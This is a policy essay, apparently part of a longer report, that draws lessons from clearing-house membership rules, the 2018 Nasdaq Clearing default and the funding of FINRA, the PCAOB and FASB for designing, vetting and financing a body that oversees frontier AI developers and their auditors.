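Suppose a power company agrees to buy electricity from a trader for delivery next year at €50 a unit. Many clearing houses enter such a deal by novation, which replaces the original contract with two new ones. The clearing house buys from the trader at €50 and sells to the company at the same price. Others use an "open offer", which makes them a party to the trade as soon as the two sides agree. CPSS-IOSCO's *Principles for financial market infrastructures* (2012), the global standard written by committees of central banks and securities regulators, accepts either method.

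If the price rises to €60, the clearing house owes the company €10 a unit and collects €10 from the trader. Price changes cost the clearing house nothing as long as both sides pay. But if the trader goes bankrupt, the clearing house must still honour the company's contract at €50 and find a replacement seller at €60.

Without clearing, the power company would have good reason to investigate the trader's finances. Once the company deals only with the clearing house, it has little reason to care who took the other side, so the clearing house has to do the checking for everyone.

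### Admission, daily checks and suspension

CPSS-IOSCO want clearing houses to publish objective entry criteria and to justify each one by the risk it controls. Financial criteria can include minimum capital, a payment into the default fund and some measure of creditworthiness. Operational criteria cover, for example, whether the firm's computer systems can handle payments on time. A clearing house may also ask for evidence of risk management expertise, and for a legal opinion that the clearing house's rules will be enforceable in a foreign member's home courts.

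Membership criteria should restrict access as little as safety allows. A clearing house can often admit a weaker firm safely by limiting the size of its positions or taking more collateral. Firms that don't qualify can trade through a member, which is responsible for their trades. This widens access but can concentrate a great deal of risk in a few large members.

After admission, a member pays initial margin on its positions, set by a model that the clearing house keeps testing. It also pays variation margin at least daily to cover any fall in their value. If a contract loses €10 a unit over a week, the member pays in stages during that week, so a missed payment reveals trouble early. The clearing house can also demand money during the day. Members must report anything that might stop them meeting the entry criteria. If a member's finances weaken, the clearing house can ask for more collateral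 or cut its limits before considering suspension.

CPSS-IOSCO also call for clearing houses to test their default procedures at least once a year with members taking part, since a clearing house may need their help in a real default. Some clearing houses borrow traders from surviving members to manage a failed member's positions, and some oblige members to bid for those positions at auction or to take a share of them if the auction fails.

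The rules have to define a default, which may be a computer failure as well as a missed payment, and say who can declare one. Automatic declarations are predictable but could bring down a healthy firm over a technical fault. Discretion avoids that mistake but allows a clearing house to hesitate over an important member, as the rating agencies did over Enron. After declaring a default, the clearing house hedges or sells the member's positions and tries to move its customers to other members. It has to work quickly because prices may keep moving against it.

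### The order in which losses fall

When a failed member leaves a loss, the clearing house covers it first with that member's money, then with some of its own capital, and only then with the other members' contributions. This sequence is called the default waterfall.

| Source of money | Pays | Loss still uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Failed member's margin | 80 | 120 |
| Failed member's share of the default fund | 10 | 110 |
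| Clearing house's own capital | 7 | 103 |
| Other members' shares of the default fund | 103 | 0 |

If the other members had only 90 in the fund, a loss of 13 would remain. The clearing house could then ask them for more money, or reduce the gains it owes to members with profitable trades. CPSS-IOSCO expect it to set out this last stage in advance, along with a plan for refilling the fund.

They also set a minimum for the money available beyond margin. An ordinary clearing house must have enough to survive the failure of its costliest member in extreme but plausible conditions. One that handles especially complex products, or that matters to the financial systems of several countries, must have enough to survive the failure of its two costliest members together. If the two largest potential losses beyond margin were 110 and 70, the first clearing house would need 110 and the second 180.

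Together the other members pay 103 of the 200, but each one alone has much less reason to police its rivals. Suppose 20 surviving members split the 103 equally, so each would lose 5.15. A closer check on the risky member would cost 1 and cut its chance of failing by 10 percentage points. On average, the check would save the survivors 10.3 in total but only about 0.5 each, so none would pay for it alone. The clearing house would save only 0.7 of its own capital, so it might not pay either, unless it also feared losing business or its licence.

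Members can solve part of this problem by sharing the cost of the check, usually through the clearing house's staff and a risk committee that includes members. They still can't see their rivals' positions, which are confidential. They may also prefer low margin requirements for themselves and hope that nobody fails. A member that can influence the entry criteria also has a reason to keep competitors out, whatever their risk.

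### One trader at Nasdaq Clearing

Nasdaq Clearing, a Swedish clearing house owned by the American exchange group Nasdaq, had one private individual as a member on its commodities market, the Norwegian trader Einar Aas. Aas had bet that Nordic and German electricity prices would move closer together, but in September 2018 they moved sharply apart. He failed to pay a margin call in full on 10 September, and Nasdaq Clearing declared him in default the next morning.

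Nasdaq Clearing invited four other members to bid in an auction, which resulted in a loss of €114 million beyond the money Aas had put up, according to *Two defaults at CCPs, 10 years apart* (BIS Quarterly Review, 2018). Nasdaq Clearing's own capital covered €7 million. The remaining €107 million came from the other members' default fund and used up almost two-thirds of its €166 million. That €107 million loss fell on 166 firms in proportion to their contributions, an average of about €640,000 each. The firms had two business days to cover it or face default themselves, according to *Nasdaq Clearing fined $36 million in Sweden over 2018 trader default* (Buli, 2021).

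In a statement that week, Nasdaq (2018) said the gap between the two prices had moved 17 times as far as it did on a normal day, and called this a "Black Swan". The explanation is incomplete, because Nasdaq Clearing had also chosen to give Aas a 50% discount on his margin. It assumed that German and Nordic prices would keep moving together, so that his two positions would offset each other. If each position alone had required 100 of margin, he would have paid 100 in total, and a move that cost him 100 on each would have left half the loss uncovered. Nasdaq Clearing also charged him nothing extra for holding a large part of a shrinking market, although such a position is expensive to sell quickly.

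When the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed ten years earlier, it left 66,390 interest-rate swaps with a nominal value of $9 trillion at a London clearing house. The clearing house closed them using about a third of Lehman's margin, and no other member lost anything. Lehman's positions were far larger than Aas's, but they were easier to close because they were more balanced and the market for them was much deeper.

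Sweden's financial regulator, Finansinspektionen, examined how Aas had been able to hold such a position. Its *Warning and administrative fine* (2021) found that Nasdaq Clearing's capital test was a fixed minimum for each category of member. The firm didn't limit members' risk relative to their capital, so a member could pass the test and then build a position of any size. The operational test required a "suitable" organisation and "sufficient" competence, with no instructions for judging either. Private individuals could join one category only because the rules didn't require its members to be companies.

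Checks after admission were also weak. Nasdaq Clearing reviewed members' capital once a year, using annual reports that could already be out of date. Until late 2018, it didn't reassess their operational capacity. It had treated daily margin payments as the best sign of a member's financial health, although a member can keep paying on time until it runs out of money.

After the default, Nasdaq announced that it had closed all the positions within 48 hours. But Finansinspektionen found that the auction had created a second set of contracts to balance Aas's, and that Nasdaq Clearing kept both sets until June 2019. The two sets didn't match exactly, so the clearing house was exposed to market movements for months, which European law forbids.

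Finansinspektionen fined the firm SEK 300 million. The appeal court, Kammarrätten i Stockholm, thought the fine disproportionate and reduced it to SEK 250 million in 2022. Sweden's highest administrative court declined to hear the case in 2023. Finansinspektionen also found an error in the firm's margin calculations, but later stressed that it had not linked this error to the 2018 losses (Finansinspektionen, 2021).

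Nasdaq Clearing told Buli that the default "showed that our system worked". This is partly fair, because the fund absorbed the loss and the market stayed open. Nasdaq Clearing also put another SEK 200 million (about €19 million) of its own money ahead of the members' fund, at first for 90 days and then until further notice (Nasdaq Clearing, 2018). This more than tripled its own share of the next loss. But 166 firms had shared the risk of Aas's failure and none of them had stopped him, as the calculation about the cost of checking would predict.

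### When the entry test keeps out competitors

A clearing house can also make its entry requirements too strict. Around 2010, SwapClear, the main clearing service for interest-rate swaps, accepted only firms with at least $5 billion of capital and a swap portfolio of $1 trillion. Few firms other than the largest dealers could qualify. Bank of New York Mellon complained that several clearing houses had turned it away because its derivatives business had too little capital. The problem became more serious in 2010, when Congress required many swaps to go through a clearing house.

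The large dealers argued on safety grounds that if one of them failed, the others would have to take over thousands of complicated contracts, and a small firm might be unable to price them or absorb its share. But the size of a firm's swap portfolio is weak evidence of whether it can pay its debts. CPSS-IOSCO warn that tests based only on size "are typically insufficiently related to risk".

In 2011, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which supervises American derivatives clearing houses, barred them from setting a minimum capital requirement above $50 million for would-be members (eCFR). That is one-hundredth of SwapClear's old minimum. Capital requirements must still rise with the risk a member brings, so a firm with $50 million can join but can't take on the positions of a giant bank. The CFTC also barred clearing houses from requiring members to have a swap portfolio of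 any particular size.

The CFTC also worried about excessive leniency. In the Federal Register's *Derivatives Clearing Organization General Provisions and Core Principles* (2011), it said that binding rules would prevent clearing houses from lowering their standards to win business from each other. A supervisor has to watch for both problems, because members have reason to keep rivals out, while a clearing house that earns fees on each trade may want to let too many in.

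The cap removed a barrier, but a 2018 review by international regulators found that a small number of firms, mostly owned by banks, still did most of the clearing for customers. Clearing for others requires expensive systems and a lot of capital, whatever the entry rules. An AI body could likewise remove unfair conditions and still find that only a few companies can afford to train frontier models.

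### What admission would test in an AI developer

For an AI body, the nearest equivalent of a clearing house member's creditworthiness is a developer's ability to keep control of its models and to act quickly when something goes wrong. The body would have to test this directly, because a developer's size doesn't reliably indicate how secure or careful it is.

To test a developer's security, the body could hire specialists to try to steal a model's parameters, or a harmless file stored under the same protection. In 2024 RAND, an American research organisation, proposed five security levels, defined by the kind of attacker a developer could withstand, from amateurs to the best-resourced governments. The body could require higher levels for models in more dangerous classes. This would avoid Nasdaq Clearing's mistake of setting one fixed minimum and letting members who met it take any amount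 of risk.

Staffing is harder to test fairly. A rule that every member must employ 200 safety researchers would be a test of size, much like SwapClear's. It would be better to check whether named people have the authority and technical access to stop a release, whether someone can cover for them at night, and whether they have ever used that power. An assessor can do this by interviewing staff and reading records of past decisions.

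The body could test a developer's incident response with an unannounced exercise that simulates criminals using one of its models to attack hospitals. It would measure how long the developer takes to find the accounts involved, block them, preserve the evidence and inform the authorities. Repeating the exercise each year would serve the same purpose as a clearing house's default drill. Cloud providers and rival developers could also take part, since a real attack might involve them.

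Admission checks would also go out of date faster than a bank's accounts. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of developers' safety and security, recommends that each audit state the assumptions behind its findings. A finding would lapse automatically when one of those assumptions stopped being true, for example because the developer had given the model new tools. Matters that change slowly, such as management, would get periodic reviews, while software would monitor the systems that change daily. This arrangement is much closer to a clearing house's daily margin call than to Nasdaq Clearing's annual review.

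A body could also copy position limits. A new member might release a model to 1,000 vetted customers, then to 100,000, and to everyone only after its safeguards had held up at each stage. A start-up could enter the market without first proving that it could manage a product with hundreds of millions of users. The limit would not work for open-weight models, because nobody can control how many people use a model after its parameters are public. The body would have to complete all its checks on those models before release.

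Suspension would be harder than in finance. A clearing house can sell a failed member's positions and move its customers elsewhere. If an AI body suspended a model that hospitals and banks relied on, they would need a substitute at once, and another developer's model might not work with their software. The body could require members to keep an older, safer version ready for use, and it could suspend particular functions, such as running code, before withdrawing a whole model. Without these measures, it would face pressure to leave a dangerous model running because so many people depended on it.

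### Could developers share one another's losses?

A default fund works for clearing because the losses are debts between members, and an auction determines their size within days. Most of the harm from an AI accident would fall on people outside the body. They would have to prove in court that a particular model caused the harm and how much they lost, which could take years.

The liability system for American nuclear power shows that a shared fund can compensate outsiders. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which Congress has extended to 2065, the operator of a large reactor must buy $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's large reactors share the excess, each paying up to about $158 million per reactor in instalments of no more than about $25 million a year. With roughly 95 reactors, their combined share is up to about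 $15 billion. Operators owe nothing above the combined limit, but Congress has promised to consider what else to do for the victims.

The act also simplifies claims. The operator's cover pays even when a supplier was at fault, and in a serious accident the operator has to give up many of the usual legal defences, so victims don't need to prove who was careless. But a release of radiation usually has one obvious source, whereas a criminal might use three companies' models to plan a cyber attack, and each company could argue that the other two had made the difference.

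Operators have never had to pay into the second layer. The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 led to about $71 million in claims and legal costs, which private insurance covered. The shared layer is therefore untested in a crisis, but the industry's response to the accident provides some evidence about mutual policing. Within months, the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, whose teams inspect and grade plants. Operators feared that another accident anywhere would turn the public and the regulator against all of them, which was probably a stronger motive than the shared payments. The payments do little to reward care, because a well-run reactor owes as much as a badly run one.

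Frontier AI has far fewer companies than the nuclear industry, so five developers would have to promise $3 billion each to match the nuclear industry's second layer. The largest could probably afford that, but the $15 billion total would be small compared with the cost of the worst accidents that people fear. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that the Covid-19 pandemic would cost the United States $16 trillion, about a thousand times that total. Developers could not raise enough money to cover a pandemic started with the help of an AI model.

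Developers might also be unable to pay when the money was due. An accident at one company would lead investors and customers to doubt the others, and governments might suspend similar models. Nuclear operators can pay in instalments because they keep selling electricity. An AI fund would be safer if members paid cash in advance, as clearing members do, though that money would then be unavailable for other uses, including safety research.

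If the body had few members, each would have more reason to pay for checks on the others. In the earlier example, 20 survivors each had too little at stake to pay for a check that cost 1. If there were only four, each would stand to lose about 26 and the check would save each of them 2.6 on average, so any one of them would find it worth paying for alone. But the check would require access to a rival's most valuable secrets, so the body's own staff or an outside assessor would have to carry it out.

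A limited fund could still be useful for accidents that cost millions or a few billion dollars. Each developer could deposit a bond that grew with the risk class of its models. After an accident, the responsible developer's bond would pay first, then the shared fund, up to a published limit. Setting the bond would take a lot of guesswork, since AI risk has no equivalent of the daily price data that clearing houses use to calculate margin. The fund would offer little compensation for a catastrophe, and it would give companies only a weak incentive to prevent one, because each company's loss would stop at the limit. For catastrophes, the body would have to rely on its power to refuse or suspend a model.

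### Who checks the assessors

Whoever tests security or runs the drills also needs vetting. Under the reported plan, SAFA would certify independent auditors, which would let the companies' own organisation decide who is fit to audit them.

Brundage and colleagues would put an official body in that role. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a non-profit that Congress created in 2002, after Enron's collapse, to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. The AI version would also be a non-profit, free to work as fast as the private sector. The government would give final approval to its standards, and it could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They recommend accreditation in tiers, with separate endorsements for specialties, so that a firm might qualify to test a developer's computer security but not its handling of biological risks. Firms that lacked some expertise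 could work together.

The paper grades audits as well as auditors, on a scale of four assurance levels. The first matches the best current practice. The second, the paper's near-term goal for the leading developers, requires more access to confidential information and less reliance on the company's word. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company at the fourth level, but nobody yet has the technical means to reach the third or fourth. An accreditation body would therefore need to stop auditors from claiming more certainty than their methods allow.

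To protect auditors' independence, the paper calls for disclosure of their financial ties and a waiting period before anyone moves between a developer and an auditor. How developers choose and pay their auditors is a larger problem. Several of the paper's many contributors work for organisations that already test models or might sell audits, so they have an interest in demand for this work. That doesn't make the proposals wrong, but it is a good reason for outsiders to write the accreditation test.

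The test should measure whether auditors find faults. An accreditation body could plant ten weaknesses in a practice system and pass any firm that found at least eight. If each weakness were an independent trial, an auditor that finds 90% of weaknesses would pass about 93% of the time, and one that finds 60% would pass about 17% of the time. Planting more weaknesses would separate good auditors from mediocre ones more clearly. A small new firm could pass as easily as a famous one, which matters because the field has too few auditors.

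An early version of California's SB 813, from 2025, would have let the state's attorney general license private organisations to certify AI models. Certification would have helped a developer defend itself in court. Applicants would have had to submit a plan for auditing models and dealing with the most serious risks. The attorney general would have considered the plan's quality, the staff's qualifications and the applicant's independence from the AI industry. The attorney general could have revoked the licence if the organisation ignored its plan, lost its independence or fell behind the technology, or if a model it had certified caused significant harm.

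The power to revoke a certifier's licence for outdated methods is unusual and well suited to AI. But the bill allowed several certifiers to compete, and they could attract developers by being lenient. The CFTC had a similar fear about competing clearing houses. The threat of losing a licence after a disaster might be too remote to keep certifiers strict. A common minimum standard, set by someone other than the certifiers, would protect better against leniency.

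AB 1405, a California Assembly bill from the same year, took a lighter approach. Auditors would have to enrol with a state agency and pay a fee before carrying out AI audits required by state law. The agency would publish a register and accept complaints about misconduct. This would help customers identify auditors with bad records, but enrolment would not be evidence of skill because the bill included no examination. A few complaints could expose a dishonest auditor, but an incompetent one might never attract any because nobody would know what it had missed.

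An Illinois bill introduced in 2025, HB 3506, would require large developers to hire a "reputable" outside auditor at least once a year to check whether they had followed their own safety protocols. The bill would create demand for audits without providing a way to decide who is qualified to do them. "Reputable" is as vague as "suitable" in Nasdaq Clearing's rules, and the company being audited would be the first to interpret it.

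## How the body raises and controls its budget

Security tests, incident drills and inspections of auditors all cost money, and anyone who can withhold that money can weaken this work. Existing bodies raise money from membership fees, compulsory levies on a wider group of companies, charges on transactions, fines and donations. These sources differ in who can cut them off, whether leniency brings in more money, and whether the body could survive the loss of one large payer.

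### FINRA fixes the rates and takes what they raise

Most of FINRA's income comes from three fees on its members. A filing in the Federal Register (2024) links these fees to a firm's revenue, trading and staff, the three things that make it costly to oversee.

The largest, the Gross Income Assessment, works in bands like an income tax. Under FINRA's *Fee Adjustment Schedule*, a firm pays $1,200 in 2026 on its first $1 million of revenue, 0.1827% on the next $24 million, 0.3909% on the next $25 million, 0.0779% on the next $50 million and 0.0549% on revenue between $100 million and $5 billion. A firm with revenue of $200 million therefore owes:

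$1,200 + $43,848 + $97,725 + $38,950 + $54,900 = $236,623

That is about 0.12% of its revenue. A medium-sized firm with $50 million in revenue pays 0.29%, while a very large one with $10 billion pays 0.06%. The trading fee is $0.000195 a share, or $1.95 on a trade of 10,000 shares. The staff fee is $225 to $245 a year for each registered person.

FINRA's board approves the budget and any fee changes, and FINRA must then file the fee changes with the SEC for public comment. The current schedule fixes most rates until 2029, but the amount they raise depends on the market. The Gross Income Assessment brought in $432.5 million in 2024 and $524.6 million in 2025 at unchanged rates, because members' revenues had grown. FINRA returned $150 million to its members in two rebates, and its *2026 Annual Budget Summary* (2026) still forecasts that reserves will grow by $165 million this year. The reserves,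 which originally came from the sale of the Nasdaq stock exchange, stood at $2.3 billion at the end of 2025, according to FINRA's *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026). That is more than a year's spending, so FINRA would have plenty of time to adjust if it lost its largest member.

FINRA's fee income doesn't depend on how strictly it treats its members. Its disciplinary cases fell by 22% in 2025, to 431, according to a law firm's count in InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers* (2026). Its fee income rose that year. The fees probably didn't cause the fall in cases, which continued a decade-long trend, but they didn't discourage it. The trading fee also creates a slight bias against rules that discourage excessive trading, because they would cost FINRA money.

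### Fines as income

FINRA imposed $74.2 million in fines in 2025, a little over 4% of its revenue. A regulator that keeps its fines could be tempted to look for offences that bring large fines, so FINRA budgets as if it will collect none. It accounts for fines separately and ignores them when it sets salaries. The board or its finance committee must approve each use, and FINRA may spend the money only on one-off projects, training and education, systems that new rules require, or refilling depleted reserves.

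FINRA's *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies* shows why this only partly removes the temptation. In 2025, $84.9 million of spending qualified under the rules. Fines covered $74.2 million, and reserves and surplus income covered the other $10.7 million. Without the fines, FINRA would have had to find the full amount elsewhere or drop some of the projects, which included better tools for its examiners.

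Critics mostly accuse FINRA of fining too little. Kahn cites Brad Bennett, FINRA's former head of enforcement, who said that some large brokerages find an occasional multimillion-dollar fine cheaper than obeying the rules.

Fines would cause more trouble in a body with only a few members. A single fine of $100 million would cover half of a $200 million budget. If the body used that money to reduce the next year's levy, the offender's rivals would profit from the fine. An AI body should pass its fines to the Treasury or to the people harmed.

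### Fixing the total first

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the auditors of listed companies, and the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which writes American accounting standards, work the other way round. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, each decides how much it needs for the year and then divides a levy among companies, roughly by their value on the stock market:

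company's share = total levy × (company's market value ÷ market value of all payers)

Listed companies will pay the PCAOB $280.3 million for 2026, and brokers and dealers another $25.7 million, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB to tighten budget in 2026*. A company with 1% of the listed companies' combined market value would owe about $2.8 million. The smallest companies pay nothing; the original rules exempted those worth less than $25 million, as PLANSPONSOR's *FASB Trustees Prepare for Legal Challenges to Fees* reported in 2003.

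The levy can't exceed the expenses it covers, so a rising stock market doesn't bring in more money for the PCAOB or FASB. Most of the levy also falls on companies that the PCAOB doesn't inspect, so an audit firm can't threaten to withhold the budget after a bad inspection. The cost to each company is usually small. In 2024, 8,706 companies paid FASB a total of $42.9 million, according to CFO Dive, an average of about $4,900.

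The weak point in the PCAOB's funding is its supervisor, the SEC. Each year the PCAOB describes its plans to the SEC, gets guidance, submits a draft budget and receives the SEC's response. Its board then adopts a final budget, which takes effect only if the SEC approves it. For 2026, the PCAOB cut its budget from $399.7 million to $362.1 million after pressure from the SEC. Accounting Today's *SEC OKs slimmer budget and salaries for PCAOB* reports that the chair's salary fell by 52% and other board members' by 42%. The levy fell by 18.4%.

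Paul Atkins, the SEC's chairman, called the agency's oversight "a crucial check" on the PCAOB's power and said the levy "functions as a tax", according to King & Spalding's *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget* (2026). Both points are reasonable, since companies can't refuse to pay and need someone to restrain the total. But the SEC's power over the budget can also weaken enforcement without any change in the law. Jack Castonguay, an accounting professor, told CFO Dive that the PCAOB might inspect fewer audits and struggle to match private-sector pay. PCAOB board member Kara Stein pointed out that Congress had expressly allowed such pay, according to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB slashes 2026 budget, board member salaries in historic move*. An AI body would rely on the same permission to pay enough to hire engineers, and its supervisor could just as easily take that benefit away by cutting the budget.

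The PCAOB isn't entirely free of Congress either, because the White House budget office applies automatic federal spending cuts to it even though its money comes from companies. The SEC's *Order Approving Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Budget* (2026) says the PCAOB must hold back 5.7% of its 2026 budget, or $20.6 million. The PCAOB can spend the withheld money the following year, so the cut mainly delays spending. But a law that creates an AI levy would need to exempt the levy explicitly from these cuts.

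### What changed when FASB stopped taking donations

FASB relied partly on donations for almost 30 years. Its donors included the big accounting firms, their professional association and some corporations, according to Cheney's *No more donations*. Shortly before the donations ended, about two-thirds of its money came from selling publications and one-third from contributions, according to Accounting Today's *Funding FASB*. Almost none came from investors, who rely on the accounts. *Funding FASB* also argues that donors expected special attention, and raises the question of how many of the sales were "contributions in disguise". It offers no proof, but an accounting firm that disliked a proposed standard could have stopped giving.

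The levy ended the fundraising. The trustees of FASB's parent foundation now approve its budget. The SEC reviews the levy and can cut off the money, which no single company can do. Some companies resisted at first. Robert Herz, then FASB's chairman, said that some considered the fee an unfair tax, while others saw a chance to "throw a monkey wrench into what we're doing", according to PLANSPONSOR's *Companies Prepare FASB Fee Boycott*.

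It is harder to say whether the standards became more independent. The same law also gave the SEC formal criteria for recognising a standard-setter, so funding was only one of several changes. A levy also doesn't determine who writes the standards. Of FASB's 43 board members up to mid-2012, 18 came directly from public accounting firms, according to the SEC Historical Society.

The foundation also expected the new levy to reduce donations to the sister board it runs, which sets accounting standards for state and local governments. The levy didn't cover that board. Companies that had given to both boards would now have to pay for one, and *Financial Accounting Foundation*, an article from the period, predicted that they would give little to the other. AI developers that had to pay a levy might likewise cut their support for outside safety research.

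### Donations and clearing fees

The IFRS Foundation, which oversees the accounting standards used in the European Union, Japan and many other countries, still depends heavily on voluntary contributions. No world government can levy a charge to fund it, and a country can use its standards without paying a fair share. Its income fell from £68 million in 2024 to £66 million in 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Global Accounting, ESG Body Cuts Costs, Seeks Funding* (2026) reports that the foundation made a surplus of £1.7 million only after aggressive cost cutting, and that it acknowledges it needs a new funding model. The IFRS Foundation (2026) says that the surplus also benefited from the timing of some countries' contributions and from putting off recruitment and technology spending until 2026.

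A clearing house usually charges for each contract it handles. At two cents a contract, 40 million contracts a day would raise $200 million over 250 trading days. The clearing house typically sets the fee itself and may offer discounts to its largest customers. This is the riskiest funding model for a safety body to copy, because a body paid per use of each AI model would lose income whenever it refused or suspended a popular one.

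| Body | Who could cut off the money | Does leniency raise income? | If the largest payer left |
|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA | The SEC could block fee increases | Only if it leads to more business for members | Reserves would cover the gap |
| PCAOB and FASB | The SEC could reject or shrink the levy | No | Thousands of other companies would share the cost |
| Clearing house | Large traders could go elsewhere | Yes, if easier terms attract trades | Serious where a few firms do most of the clearing |
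| IFRS Foundation | Any large contributor | Possibly, if it pleases contributors | It would have to cut costs or find another donor |

### What an AI body might cost

Thomas puts the pay of a good AI engineer at roughly $1 million a year. The other inputs below are assumptions, chosen to show how a $200 million budget might break down. FINRA's costs offer some guide to the pay of non-engineers. It spent about $290,000 per employee on pay and benefits in 2025, including one-off severance payments.

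| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers | 80 at $1 million | $80 million |
| Other staff | 60 at $300,000 | $18 million |
| Computing power | 20 assessments, each using 1,000 AI chips for six weeks at $3 per chip-hour | $60 million |
| Secure facilities | 2 sites at $15 million | $30 million |
| Outside specialists and savings | | $12 million |
| Total | | $200 million |

Computing power is the least certain item. If each assessment needed ten times as much, the total would rise to about $740 million. That could easily happen if models worked on tasks for days at a time and the assessors had to repeat each test many times.

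The industry could afford either amount. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital investment in 2026, according to a Financial Times count after their first-quarter results. A $200 million budget is about 0.03% of that, and $740 million is about 0.1%. Some of the $725 billion is unrelated to frontier models, but the total also excludes OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Dividing the bill among developers

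Hassabis wants the leading developers to pay for the body directly. Because there are so few of them, the formula for splitting the cost matters a great deal. The table divides $200 million among five invented developers. Company C spends heavily on computing but earns little directly from AI, because it mostly puts its models into free products supported by advertising.

| Developer | AI revenue | Spending on compute | Equal charge | Charge by revenue | Charge by compute |
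|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $60 billion | $40 billion | $40 million | $120 million | $53 million |
| B | $30 billion | $30 billion | $40 million | $60 million | $40 million |
| C | $8 billion | $50 billion | $40 million | $16 million | $67 million |
| D | $1.5 billion | $25 billion | $40 million | $3 million | $33 million |
| E | $0.5 billion | $5 billion | $40 million | $1 million | $7 million |

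An equal charge would take 8% of E's revenue and less than 0.1% of A's. It would be simple to collect but would discourage start-ups from crossing the membership threshold. A charge by revenue is the easiest for small companies, but it makes the body dependent on A for 60% of its money. It also undercharges C, and other companies could copy C by reporting their AI income as income from something else. A charge by compute spreads the cost better and tracks the scale of what the body has to examine. Charging half by revenue and half by compute would cut A's share to 43% and make the charge harder to avoid by relabelling income.

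The body should set the total it will collect in fees in advance, as the PCAOB does, whatever formula it uses to divide that total among developers. If it instead charged each developer a flat 0.2% of revenue, it would lose fee income each time it delayed a profitable model.

Without a statute, the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI couldn't compel anyone to pay, so its finances would look more like FASB's before 2002, with far fewer donors. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic split $200 million equally, each would pay about $67 million, and one departure would remove a third of the budget. The founders could reduce this risk by paying another $200 million upfront into a reserve, which would cover the missing third for three years while the body kept testing and looked for another payer. This would make a developer's threat to leave much less effective. Signed multi-year funding commitments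 would also help if developers still owed the money after leaving.

### Thomas's levy on computing power

Thomas proposes collecting the money from compute providers, the companies that run the data centres. These providers would pass the cost on to their customers, so everyone who uses AI on American infrastructure would bear part of it. The body would draw up its own budget for the supervisor's approval, and the statute would set a minimum and a maximum levy as a percentage of spending on compute.

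If customers spent $400 billion a year on covered computing, a levy of 0.05% would raise $200 million. A company with a $10 million computing bill would pay $5,000 if its provider passed on the whole cost. A provider might absorb some of it to keep customers who could easily move abroad, but few would move a data centre to save 0.05%. The levy should apply only to advanced AI chips, because if it covered all cloud services, a hospital that only stored patient records would help pay for testing frontier models.

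Google also runs its models in its own data centres, where no customer pays a bill. A fee based on a percentage of cloud bills would therefore miss some of the largest users. Charging for each hour a chip runs, whoever owns it, would cover them, though the body would need reliable usage records.

The levy would reach some companies that membership fees miss. A Chinese developer would contribute if it served American customers from an American data centre, and anyone who ran an open-weight model there would pay like any other user. But a foreign developer that trained its model in its own country would pay nothing for the training, and nothing at all if it also served Americans from abroad. A company that ran an open-weight model on its own machines would also pay nothing, unless the law treated it as a compute provider. These gaps would cost the body little money at such low rates, but they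 are a bigger problem for fairness, because the body might have to test models whose makers had paid nothing.

Thomas is only partly right that spreading the cost would weaken any single developer's hold over the body. Google is both a developer and a compute provider, and Microsoft has invested heavily in OpenAI, as Amazon has in Anthropic, so the same few groups would collect most of the levy. They couldn't lawfully withhold it, so their influence would come mainly from lobbying over the rate, which is still a large improvement on donations.

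The minimum would also protect against cuts like the one the SEC imposed on the PCAOB. But limits in dollars, adjusted for inflation and the number of models to assess, would follow the body's needs more closely than percentages of spending. With limits of 0.03% and 0.08%, the body could raise between $120 million and $320 million from $400 billion of spending. If spending doubled, it would have to collect at least $240 million, whether or not it had more work. If an AI slump halved spending, it could collect at most $160 million, at a time when struggling developers might be cutting their own safety teams.

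### The case for public money

Taxpayers would benefit from preventing a catastrophe, so they could reasonably pay to prevent one. Public money would remove the developers' financial leverage altogether and make elected politicians answerable for the budget, but they might not provide enough. For the 2024 financial year, Congress allowed up to $10 million for the American testing institute that later became CAISI, which would pay for ten engineers at Thomas's rate. Britain gave an initial £100 million in 2023 to the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute. Both figures predate the models that prompted the 2026 proposals, but the gap suggests that political will matters more than the source of the money.

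Thomas concedes that Congress could in theory let a public agency charge the industry and pay market salaries, but he doubts it would ever allow civil servants to earn $1 million. The British institute advertises technical posts at far less and has still attracted researchers from leading developers, including its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, who came from Google DeepMind. Some specialists will evidently accept lower pay for public work, though a body that needed 80 of them might not find enough.

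Even Thomas's design needs some public money. He suggests that the supervisor test open-weight models at public expense and keep a register of those that pass, since their developers have no reason to pay and charging each user for a test would repeat the same work. If a model failed, whoever resubmitted it with a proposed fix would pay for the new test. Classified testing also suits public funding, because the agencies that need the results could then pay for secure sites and cleared staff that developers have no say over.

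## What happens when the assessed company pays the assessor

A levy pays for a body's work as a whole, so no single finding changes what the body earns. A credit rating agency instead charges each issuer for rating its bonds, and an issuer that dislikes the result can take its next bond to a rival. Frontier developers would have the same power over outside assessors if they could choose which ones to hire, which may happen if SAFA certifies auditors and leaves the hiring to its members.

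### How issuers came to pay

For about sixty years, investors paid for credit ratings. John Moody introduced his letter grades for railway bonds in 1909 and sold them in printed manuals, so an agency that rated a weak railway too highly misled its own customers. Moody's and Fitch began charging bond issuers in 1970, and S&P did the same for corporate bonds in 1974.

Economists have offered several explanations for why rating agencies began charging bond issuers instead of investors. Photocopiers had made it easy to read a rating manual without buying one. In June 1970 the Penn Central railway went bankrupt and defaulted on its short-term debt, after which nervous lenders wanted reassurance and sound borrowers were willing to pay for it. Rules that kept many banks and funds from buying low-rated bonds also created demand for ratings. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield,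 2020) uses the law professor Frank Partnoy's term for what issuers were buying, a "regulatory license" to sell to those institutions.

The one real advantage of issuer-pays is that everyone can see the grades for free. The old system also had conflicts of interest. A fund that already owns a bond doesn't want an agency to downgrade it, and a bank that must hold more capital against low-graded bonds may prefer a generous agency. But under issuer-pays, the party with the most to gain from a good grade chooses the agency.

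### When a generous grade pays

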